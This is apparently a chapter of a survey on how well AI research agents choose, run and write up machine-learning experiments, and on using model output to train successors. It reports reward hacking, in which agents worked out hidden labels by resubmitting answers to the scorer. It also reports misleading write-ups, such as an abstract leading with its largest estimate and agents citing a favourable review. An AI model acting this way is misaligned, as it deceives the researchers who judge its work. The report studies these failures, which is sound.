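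*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research ideas develop, attributes the gap partly to the fact that reviewers who see only an idea often speculate about results that reviewers of a finished project can see. Scores before execution were mostly weak predictors of scores afterwards. Among the model's ideas, the ones rated more exciting before execution even tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. The agent's selection method may have made this worse. Picking the best-looking of 200 proposals favours good ideas but also ideas that look better than they are, and the second effect is weaker when a person chooses among a handful.

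Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can propose. But judging ideas by reading them still has the same problem, and the more informative tests of 2026 involve running the experiments.

### Ranking candidates before running them

An agent can write a candidate solution quickly and then needs hours on a chip to find out how good it is. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added a step between writing and running:

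1. The agent takes its best solution so far and writes 15 modified versions.
2. A language model, the preference model, compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. It sees their plans and code, along with the scores of earlier attempts.
3. The agent runs only the winner, records its score and starts again.

They tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one H200 chip for each attempt. A score of 0 means the worst result any agent had obtained, and 1 means the best published result. Without the preference model, the agent averaged 0.684. With it, the agent reached that score in 14.88 hours and finished at 0.711. A second version, which ran small pilot experiments before choosing, reached 0.684 in 15.50 hours and finished at 0.729. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score, without counting the extra time, would have given 0.748. Choosing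 by reading alone therefore closed about 42 percent of the gap between 0.684 and 0.748, and reading with pilot experiments closed about 70 percent.

The 24-hour clock excludes the time the language model takes to compare candidates. For the version without pilots, that time was about 40 minutes, and counting it lowers the score only to 0.708. The advantage is not very consistent. A randomly chosen run with either preference model beat a randomly chosen run without one about 59 percent of the time, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50 percent.

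A separate test on 1,000 pairs of past solutions better shows how much a model can judge from text. The preference model had to pick the solution in each pair that led to the better final result, so guessing would be right half the time. Three frontier models working from text alone were right 65 to 67 percent of the time, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69 percent. Letting a model run pilot experiments for five minutes raised accuracy much more, to 79 percent, and four hours of pilots raised it to 84 percent.

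These candidates all aimed at a fixed score. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom and compared their predictions with the outcomes of all the experiments they proposed. Six current models received seven NLP papers from August and September 2026, along with the code. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a small team of copies. Each time, it proposed five cheap experiments, set a threshold for each result to pass, gave the probability that it would, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three other model instances judged the results.

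Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for experiment i, and oᵢ is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by giving every experiment the pass rate seen on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five written proposals, forecast about as well, so the agents' reading of the code and their literature searches had not measurably improved their forecasts.

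The agents' rankings were less impressive. In 38 percent of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Always choosing the first experiment the agent wrote down would have done about as well. The agents tended to list obvious follow-ups first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they had listed them.

The proposals were better than the rankings. The judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. But most experiments stayed close to the source paper, with 66 percent building on it, 24 percent checking one of its claims, and 5 percent opening a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a correctness argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

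Language models produced all of these labels, and no people did the same exercise for comparison. Model judges may share the agents' preferences. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviews, model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. In Kanke's study, the judges ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so they may have undervalued the more unusual experiments.

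### Designing the next experiment

Most tests of research agents measure judgement and programming together, since a good plan fails if the code is wrong. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in English. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without advice. The Researcher reads the report and decides what to try next. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder must send it back rather than fill the gap itself.

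Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published another that they didn't use. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is that model's loss averaged equally over the nine languages. The Researcher has 40 hours on one H100 chip to work out how strictly to filter the pages and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

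For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and the same budget, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

C(s) is the number of GPU-hours needed to reach score s. If the expert baseline takes 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so s is the final score of the weaker run. If the expert's run ends after 40 GPU-hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is again 2, however much the model improved after that. A separate measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks using geometric means, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another averages to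 1. They compare the oldest and newest models with reference models closer to their own level, then convert the results.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Human experts (best per task) | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
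| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.27–0.95 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
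| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.09 | 0.04–0.19 | 0.23 |
| o3 | 0.08 | 0.04–0.16 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.02–0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the experts' result. The intervals are wide because results vary greatly between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one way, because it sets their average over six runs against the best human attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

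Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. The performance multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually flattens out, and the last small improvements take many hours. The best models now reach an expert's result considerably sooner, but then improve on it by only 9 to 14 percent.

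The Researcher's job in TasteVal consists of reading and writing, so it tests fairly directly whether language skill is enough. GPT-4 wrote fluent English in 2023 but scored 0.03. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that Opus 5.5 scores about 85 times as much, so fluency alone was evidently not enough. We can't tell from the test what made the difference, because newer models have had more training of nearly every kind.

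The tasks are also better defined than laboratory work, where nobody supplies a reliable measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so they might have done worse too.

Anthropic has tested the same skill on its own researchers' work. From sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, it picked 129 moments when a researcher pursued a direction that delayed the work before it got back on course. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the time,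 and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

These percentages don't mean that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. It's a bit like measuring a chess program against a grandmaster's blunders. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the human's next move was strong, and there the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If a share d of all decisions were detours, a model with these two success rates would win

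0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of the time, which exceeds one half only when d is above 68 percent. Researchers presumably don't go wrong that often. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, since the models faced the same moments. Even so, the judge saw only what followed from the human's choice, and nobody carried out the models' suggestions.

### Knowing when to stop

Human experts still seem better at giving up on experiments. On average, they cancelled about five in each TasteVal run, while Opus 5.5 cancelled 1.6 and GPT-6 Astra 0.14, or one in every seven runs. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled an experiment only when something had broken. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time.

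The experts were also more careful about chance. Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives slightly different scores. The experts with the strongest runs measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. If runs that differ only in their seed vary by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 is no reason to keep an idea. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, so it had little basis for telling a real improvement from a lucky run.

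Some of this may depend on how much the model thinks. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a version of Opus 5 that could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. It began recording numerical predictions and listing conditions for stopping an experiment, and it cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.25. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, at 53 percent higher cost. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance, but the behaviour changed without new training.

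### Who asks the new questions

All these tests give the model a problem, or at least a paper to start from. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that the important ability is finding the problem in the first place. He was responding to a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf thought current models were good at answering questions, but that an Einstein in a data center would have to ask "questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask", as Fortune (2025) quotes him. He made a comparison with Go, saying that mastering it is impressive but inventing a game like it is harder.

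Wolf also said that a great discovery is rarely the most likely output and more often the most interesting one. This is a direct objection to the language argument, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text. Reinforcement learning can move a model towards an unlikely answer when that answer passes an automatic check, but it is hard to see how such a check could test whether a question is interesting.

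Anthropic answers this kind of objection without naming Wolf. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Anthropic says Claude is already good at that kind of work. It adds that research taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a time and then learns, as it learned to explain jokes. It concedes that nobody knows whether current training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose problems.

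Wolf can point to the shortage of new directions in rTaste and the many duplicates in the 2024 study. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none contained a structural component absent from the literature, but the human experts' submissions didn't either. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known components, and 8 percent modified a known component. People with 40 GPU-hours and a score to improve apparently don't invent much, so the lack of inventions by models under the same conditions is weak evidence that they can't invent.

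The same figures support Anthropic's point about incremental work, at least on small tasks with clear scores, since models overtook the experts by tuning and recombining published work. The rise in compute multipliers supports Anthropic's suggestion that taste is learnable, but only for designing experiments on a given problem. rTaste also offers some evidence about originality. Its reviewers rated about 60 percent of GPT-6 Astra's experiments as going beyond the paper in a way few researchers would list, compared with 10 percent of Fable 5.1's. Such a large difference between two models of the same generation suggests that staying close to the source depends at least partly on training, and is not just a limit all language models share.

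The remaining disagreement is about how far incremental work can go before it needs another idea on the scale of the Transformer, and experiments that last a few days can't settle it. Laboratories still leave the choice of problems to people. Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier companies in February and March 2026, which found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

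## Running experiments and finishing a research project

Suppose the laboratory accepts the proposal for a new normalisation step and gives the researcher some compute. Someone still has to run the experiments, work out what they show and write up the result. If an agent does this work, how hard it is depends a lot on the instructions. "Make this training script run faster" includes a goal and a way to measure it. If the agent is told to "find out when this kind of normalisation helps", it has no such measure and has to decide what would count as an answer.

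In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort tests of research agents in a similar way. A program scores the result in most tests, and people judge it in a few. Agents now do very well on tests scored by a program but have done much worse when an expert judges the finished paper.

### A fixed goal and a stopwatch

Anthropic gives each new model the same task before release. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

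Speed-ups multiply, which helps explain how the figure got so large. Five changes that each make the code 30 percent faster make it 3.7 times as fast in total (1.3⁵), and fifteen make it 51 times as fast. An agent that can write and time a change within minutes can try many of them. Nobody has reported how far the person would get in a month.

Anthropic warns that the speedup multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs speed up far less. It puts more weight on comparing models with each other and with people, since they all started from the same code. By that comparison, models went from roughly matching what a person achieves in an afternoon to far exceeding it in a year.

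RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, gave agents and human experts seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that on AI research tasks, agents of 2024 and 2025 beat experts when time was short and lost when it was long. It found no later results for those tests. Scores on related tests have since risen a lot. On MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17 percent in October 2024 to 64 percent in February 2026. The company Prime Intellect reports that its agents beat its human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model.

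### Nine goals for one small model

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested agents on nine goals in the same setting. The starting point is a program that trains a language model with 50 million parameters for ten minutes on one chip. An agent may change the network's design, the training procedure and the way the finished model runs. It has 100 experiments to reduce one quantity, such as the number of parameters, the memory or the training time. Each goal has the form

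minimise Target(p), subject to L(p) < τ and Resources(p) < b

- p is the program that the agent submits.
- Target(p) is the quantity to reduce.
- L(p) is the model's loss on text it hasn't seen, and τ is the highest loss allowed, here 1.05 bits per byte of text.
- Resources(p) covers other costs, such as memory, and b is the limit on each.

The limits rule out trivial solutions, such as a tiny model that predicts nothing. In separate searches with Claude Opus 5, the best programs cut parameters from 50.3 million to 13.2 million, peak memory from 44 to 0.37 gibibytes, and the time to reach the required loss from 600 to 210 seconds.

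Agents also let a model's performance worsen almost to the permitted limit to make it smaller. When the researchers raised the permitted loss from 1.05 to 2.0 in a shorter search, the smallest model shrank from 18.9 million parameters to 0.69 million, with a loss of 1.9963. The agent was following its instructions to save parameters within the permitted loss. The people who wrote the task were responsible for deciding how much loss was acceptable.

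The comparison also included a statistical search method with no language model, which adjusts a fixed list of settings. It received the same kind of score after every experiment as the agents did, and it came last. The agents could write programs that adjusting settings could not produce. In one case, an agent replaced eight separate blocks of the network with a single block applied eight times, and added learned multipliers so that each pass could have a different strength. Because the checks were the same, the result is evidence against the view that automatic checks alone explain the agents' success. Much of the difference came from the ability to write new code, although a better search method might have narrowed the gap.

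Elaborate scaffolds did not consistently beat a simple one that changes one program step by step and keeps the improvements. The simple scaffold ranked second of six with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AutoScientists, a system of several cooperating agents, ranked first with Opus 5 but fifth with Astra. It used an average of only 30 of its 100 experiments with Astra, compared with 85 with Opus 5, which may partly explain its lower rank.

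The winning programs were better suited to the ten-minute test than to longer training. When the researchers retrained six of them for an hour, several stayed ahead of the original program for 40 or 50 minutes, but all six were behind by the end. One reached its half-hour quality with 43 percent fewer tokens than the original needed. In two programs the researchers examined, the agents had set the learning rate, which controls the size of the training adjustments, to fall to zero or nearly zero before the half-hour mark. The underlying ideas held up better in longer training. An agent that could choose from all the discoveries, with an hour of training per experiment, built a model of the original size with a loss of 0.911, compared with 0.930 for the original program.

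### A given problem and a free choice of method

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that left more to the agents. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model, called the teacher, had half a billion parameters, and the strong model, called the student, had four billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, after training on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

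The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

- w is the weak teacher's score.
- c is the score of the strong student when it trains on correct answers.
- s is the score of the strong student when it has only the teacher's labels.

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80 percent of the time, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75 percent has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap.

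Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, which in this example would mean 64.6 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 0.97 of the gap, equivalent to 79.4 percent. The agents worked 800 hours in total, or about 89 each, and cost roughly $18,000. Each worked on its own copy of the code and shared results through a forum.

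One of their methods, which scored 0.75, checks whether training examples with similar internal representations in the strong model have the same label from the teacher. If they do, the label is probably correct. The method combines this check with three related signals and trains only on the better half of the examples.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the four published methods and could invent new ones. But the extra hours matter little to anyone who wants the problem solved, because they cost only $22 each.

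People also chose the problem, built the scoring system and tried to remove patterns that would let an agent score well without solving it. They gave each agent a different, somewhat vague direction to start in. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered just under three times as much as the researchers had, well short of 0.97. But prescribing a detailed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to planning to writing code, led to worse results than letting the agents first test a doubtful assumption with a small experiment.

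Agents could still exploit the scoring system. They could submit answers as often as they liked, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified cheating entries, but had predicted none of the tricks.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also tested the methods on other tasks. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method and suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, so this is weak evidence that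 the ideas can't work at scale. It does show that scoring 0.97 on two small models is still far from producing an improvement that a laboratory can use.

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, suggests that better scoring solves part of the transfer problem. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Its score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so gains of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 scored 0 rather than the 0.4 an ordinary average would give. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

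On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when agents optimised a single benchmark, their results did not generalise. The target models had only about two to seven billion parameters, so even the larger ones were far from the frontier.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the ideas covered. The researchers point out that this comparison is unfair because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by measurement error, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations too high.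 The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

### An open question, with a paper at the end

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the agent try to answer each question without seeing the paper. The agent could not look up the findings, because they were not on the web or in any training data. Researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

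One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for spreadsheet-like data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone has the correct answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 in language model credits, further credits for experiments, its own computer and open web access. The researchers gave each agent five days, then extended the limit to six.

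The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews, thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting.

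They rejected both papers anyway.

| | Personality question | Alarm question |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Credits for the language model spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| When the agent settled on a direction | After 5 hours, with 42 planned | About 40 hours earlier than planned |
| References, agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References, original paper | 52 | 69 |

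Both agents settled on a direction far too early. The one with the personality question had planned to compare three methods over a day and a half or more, but after the first gave some positive results, the agent never properly tried the others. The agent with the alarm question tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets, dropped all of them within fourteen hours, and decided to write a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none could work.

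A little arithmetic shows why a small experiment is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an idea has a 20 percent chance of being right. The experiment is so small that it detects a real effect only 30 percent of the time, and it gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16

The agent has learned almost nothing, since the chance has fallen only from 20 percent to 16. A negative result from an experiment that detects a real effect 90 percent of the time would have lowered the chance to under 3 percent. The agents could have run bigger experiments, but they left most of their credits unspent.

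They didn't change course after criticism either. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer, a second instance of the model that saw only the paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds across the two projects. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The task may have contributed to this, because it required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure.

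These failures came from weighing criticisms badly, not from misunderstanding the text. The reviewing model produced essentially Nguyen's criticism, that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing works, and also Africa's, that the personality traits were hand-picked. But it listed these fatal problems beside many small ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

The model is not the obvious reason these agents did worse. They ran on Opus 4.8, which also powered the successful agents in the follow-up study on bad behaviour and is newer than the Opus 4.6 that recovered 97 percent of the gap. In those studies, a program scored each attempt so the agents knew how far they still had to go, whereas the agents here had only written criticism and their own judgement. The missing score is the most likely explanation for the difference, but this isn't proven, because other things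 also differed, including the number of agents and the questions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there are other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A software bug forced the agents to restart their sessions 19 times in all. The original authors had spent months on their questions, although the agents hardly ran out of time.

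To check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The model spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on going through hypotheses, with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. The researchers plan a larger study with newer models. No replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so the results may not hold for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

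It is also unclear how much this kind of research matters to the self-improvement loop. Kirgis and colleagues note that frontier development might depend mainly on improving well-defined scores, in which case an agent that can't write a good conference paper could still greatly speed up that development.

### Getting a paper accepted

Some developers have built systems that take a project all the way to a manuscript. The best known is the AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The 2024 version needed a person to write a template for each experiment, but the second version, released in 2025, did not. Sakana submitted three of the newer version's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers didn't know who had written them. One paper scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

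A workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference. It usually accepts preliminary work and a larger share of submissions than the main conference, which expects complete studies and rejects most papers. Another system, Intology's Zochi, had a paper accepted in 2025 to the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language processing. According to Kirgis and colleagues, however, people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

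An acceptance is weaker evidence than it sounds, even at a main conference. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also generate papers cheaply and submit many of them. If a weak paper has a 15 percent chance of getting in, a developer who submits ten has about an 80 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three papers, which makes its result easier to interpret than if it had announced only the acceptance.

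Systems that produce whole papers, such as the AI Scientist, are not necessarily the best at running experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares several agents on 18 automatically scored machine-learning tasks. A version of AIDE, an agent that repeatedly edits code to improve a score, finished ahead of both versions of the AI Scientist. The differences between the leading agents were small compared with the variation from run to run.

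### What automated reviewers catch

If AI systems write papers faster than people can read them, other AI systems will have to do much of the reviewing. They seem to be good at checking whether reported numbers can be reproduced. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five projects in which agents chose both the question and the method. A reviewer built into the process reran the work behind every first draft and reproduced all the reported numbers. It gave every draft the top mark for verifiability but low marks for novelty, generality and clarity, and asked for major revisions to four of the five.

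The main faults were in how the agents interpreted the numbers, and rerunning the code would not have revealed them. In one project, the same database supplied both the correct answers and the labels being tested. In another, the abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. A third project tested an adjustment that had very little to correct, so its finding of no effect was predictable.

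The agents accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings, at least in part. They added the missing conditions and rewrote the abstracts to match the evidence. The papers became more accurate, but these revisions could not make the research questions more interesting. Nobody reviewed the final versions.

Automated reviewers are less reliable at judging whether a paper is good enough. One of the tools that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised severely, and both agents cited the favourable opinion in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It never accepted a bad paper, but that proves little, because a reviewer that rejects everything wouldn't either. Testing whether it can recognise good work would require giving it good papers too.

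### Checking a project before believing the paper

Suppose an agent returns a polished paper claiming that a new normalisation step lowers a model's loss by 1 percent. The supervisor can learn very little from the quality of the writing, since good prose is what language models produce most easily. Human raters in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) faced a similar problem when they compared agents' attempts to recreate a missing figure from a paper. They were instructed to ignore differences in layout and judge the scientific approach, mainly from the agent's write-up and the record of its work.

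The supervisor can start by having someone run the code on a fresh machine. If the run doesn't reproduce the 1 percent, the project isn't finished. If it does, she has ruled out invented numbers but few other problems.

She should then compare the experiments with a plan that the agent wrote before it saw any results. In *rTaste*, an auditor had to list every departure from the plan, including changes to sample sizes, controls and the handling of failed cases, and judge whether each could have affected the result. In the follow-up study on bad behaviour, agents had to write up each method before training, and the system then locked the text. If the plan listed five datasets and the paper reports three, she should first ask about the missing two.

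The log of the work shows what the agent did after a disappointing result. It is a good sign if the agent ran a larger experiment or tried a different approach. If it added caveats for ten rounds and left most of the budget unspent, that suggests it stopped investigating and kept editing. The conclusion should also be no broader than the tests. An agent that tested six signals on artificial data and found that they all failed may have a sound result, but it would need a much better argument to conclude that no signal can work.

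Finally, she can test the claim in a setting the agent never searched, such as another dataset, a larger model or a longer run. If a change helps in a ten-minute run, she should try it in a run of at least an hour before anyone builds on it. All six of the retrained Arena programs would have failed that test.

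## Using a model's text to train the next model

If the new normalisation step still works in longer runs, the laboratory can use it to train its next model. Apart from the chips, nearly everything needed for that training is text: documents for pretraining, example questions and answers for later training, the code that runs the job, and tests of whether the model improved. A fluent model can write at least a first version of all of these.

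A language model's output can be used in almost any part of its successor's training, though it may contain errors wherever it is used. The model can write training code, invent tasks and describe what a good answer to a question looks like. AlphaGo could do none of these because it produced only moves, although its games against itself could train a stronger Go program. A robot controller outputs motor commands, so people have to write the whole training pipeline around it.

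### Instructions, reasoning and feedback

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers correct this in post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining, partly by showing the model many instructions with good responses. People need creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, as *Self-Instruct* (2022) points out, so its method has a pretrained model do most of the writing:

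1. People write a small set of example tasks. There were 175, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023).
2. The model sees some of them and writes new tasks, with a response to each.
3. A filter removes low-quality and repetitive tasks, and the rest join the pool.
4. After many rounds, developers train the model on the pool.

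No step checks whether a response is true. The method probably works because the model picked up many of the answers in pretraining and mainly has to learn to give them when asked. Alpaca, a 2023 model, was trained the same way, but its new tasks and responses came from a stronger OpenAI model. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, can bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one, but the stronger model has to exist first.

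In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with responses, which were web pages written by people, and worked back to the instructions. A model wrote an instruction that each page might answer, then selected the best pairs. After two rounds, their model outperformed all others on one leaderboard among those that were built from the same base model and used no distillation.

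Eric Zelikman and colleagues used a firmer check in 2022 with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers, and the developers keep the reasoning that reaches the right answer. If the model gets a question wrong, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They train the model on all the reasoning they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model. People write only a few examples of reasoning but must supply all the answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses the same kind of check but also learns from failed attempts, which STaR discards.

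Many qualities of a good response cannot be checked against an answer key. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to train models on such qualities. The model responds to a harmful request, criticises its own response against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten responses. The model then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices become the reward in reinforcement learning. People write the principles and still judge which responses are helpful, but they no longer label which are harmful.

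Of these methods, Constitutional AI depends most on language skill, because applying a written principle to a passage mostly requires understanding both. Its weakness is that the same model writes and grades the responses, so if it misreads a principle, it may write a bad response and then approve it.

### What a filter lets through

A small calculation shows how much depends on the check. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a set of problems and gets 30 percent right. The checker passes every correct attempt but also wrongly passes 5 percent of the bad ones. The training set then contains 300 good examples and 35 bad ones (5 percent of 700), so nearly 90 percent of it is correct, although the model itself was right less than a third of the time. In general, the correct share is

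p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the model's success rate and f is the share of bad attempts that the checker passes. On harder problems, the same checker does much worse:

| Model's success rate | Good examples kept | Bad examples kept | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 35 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |

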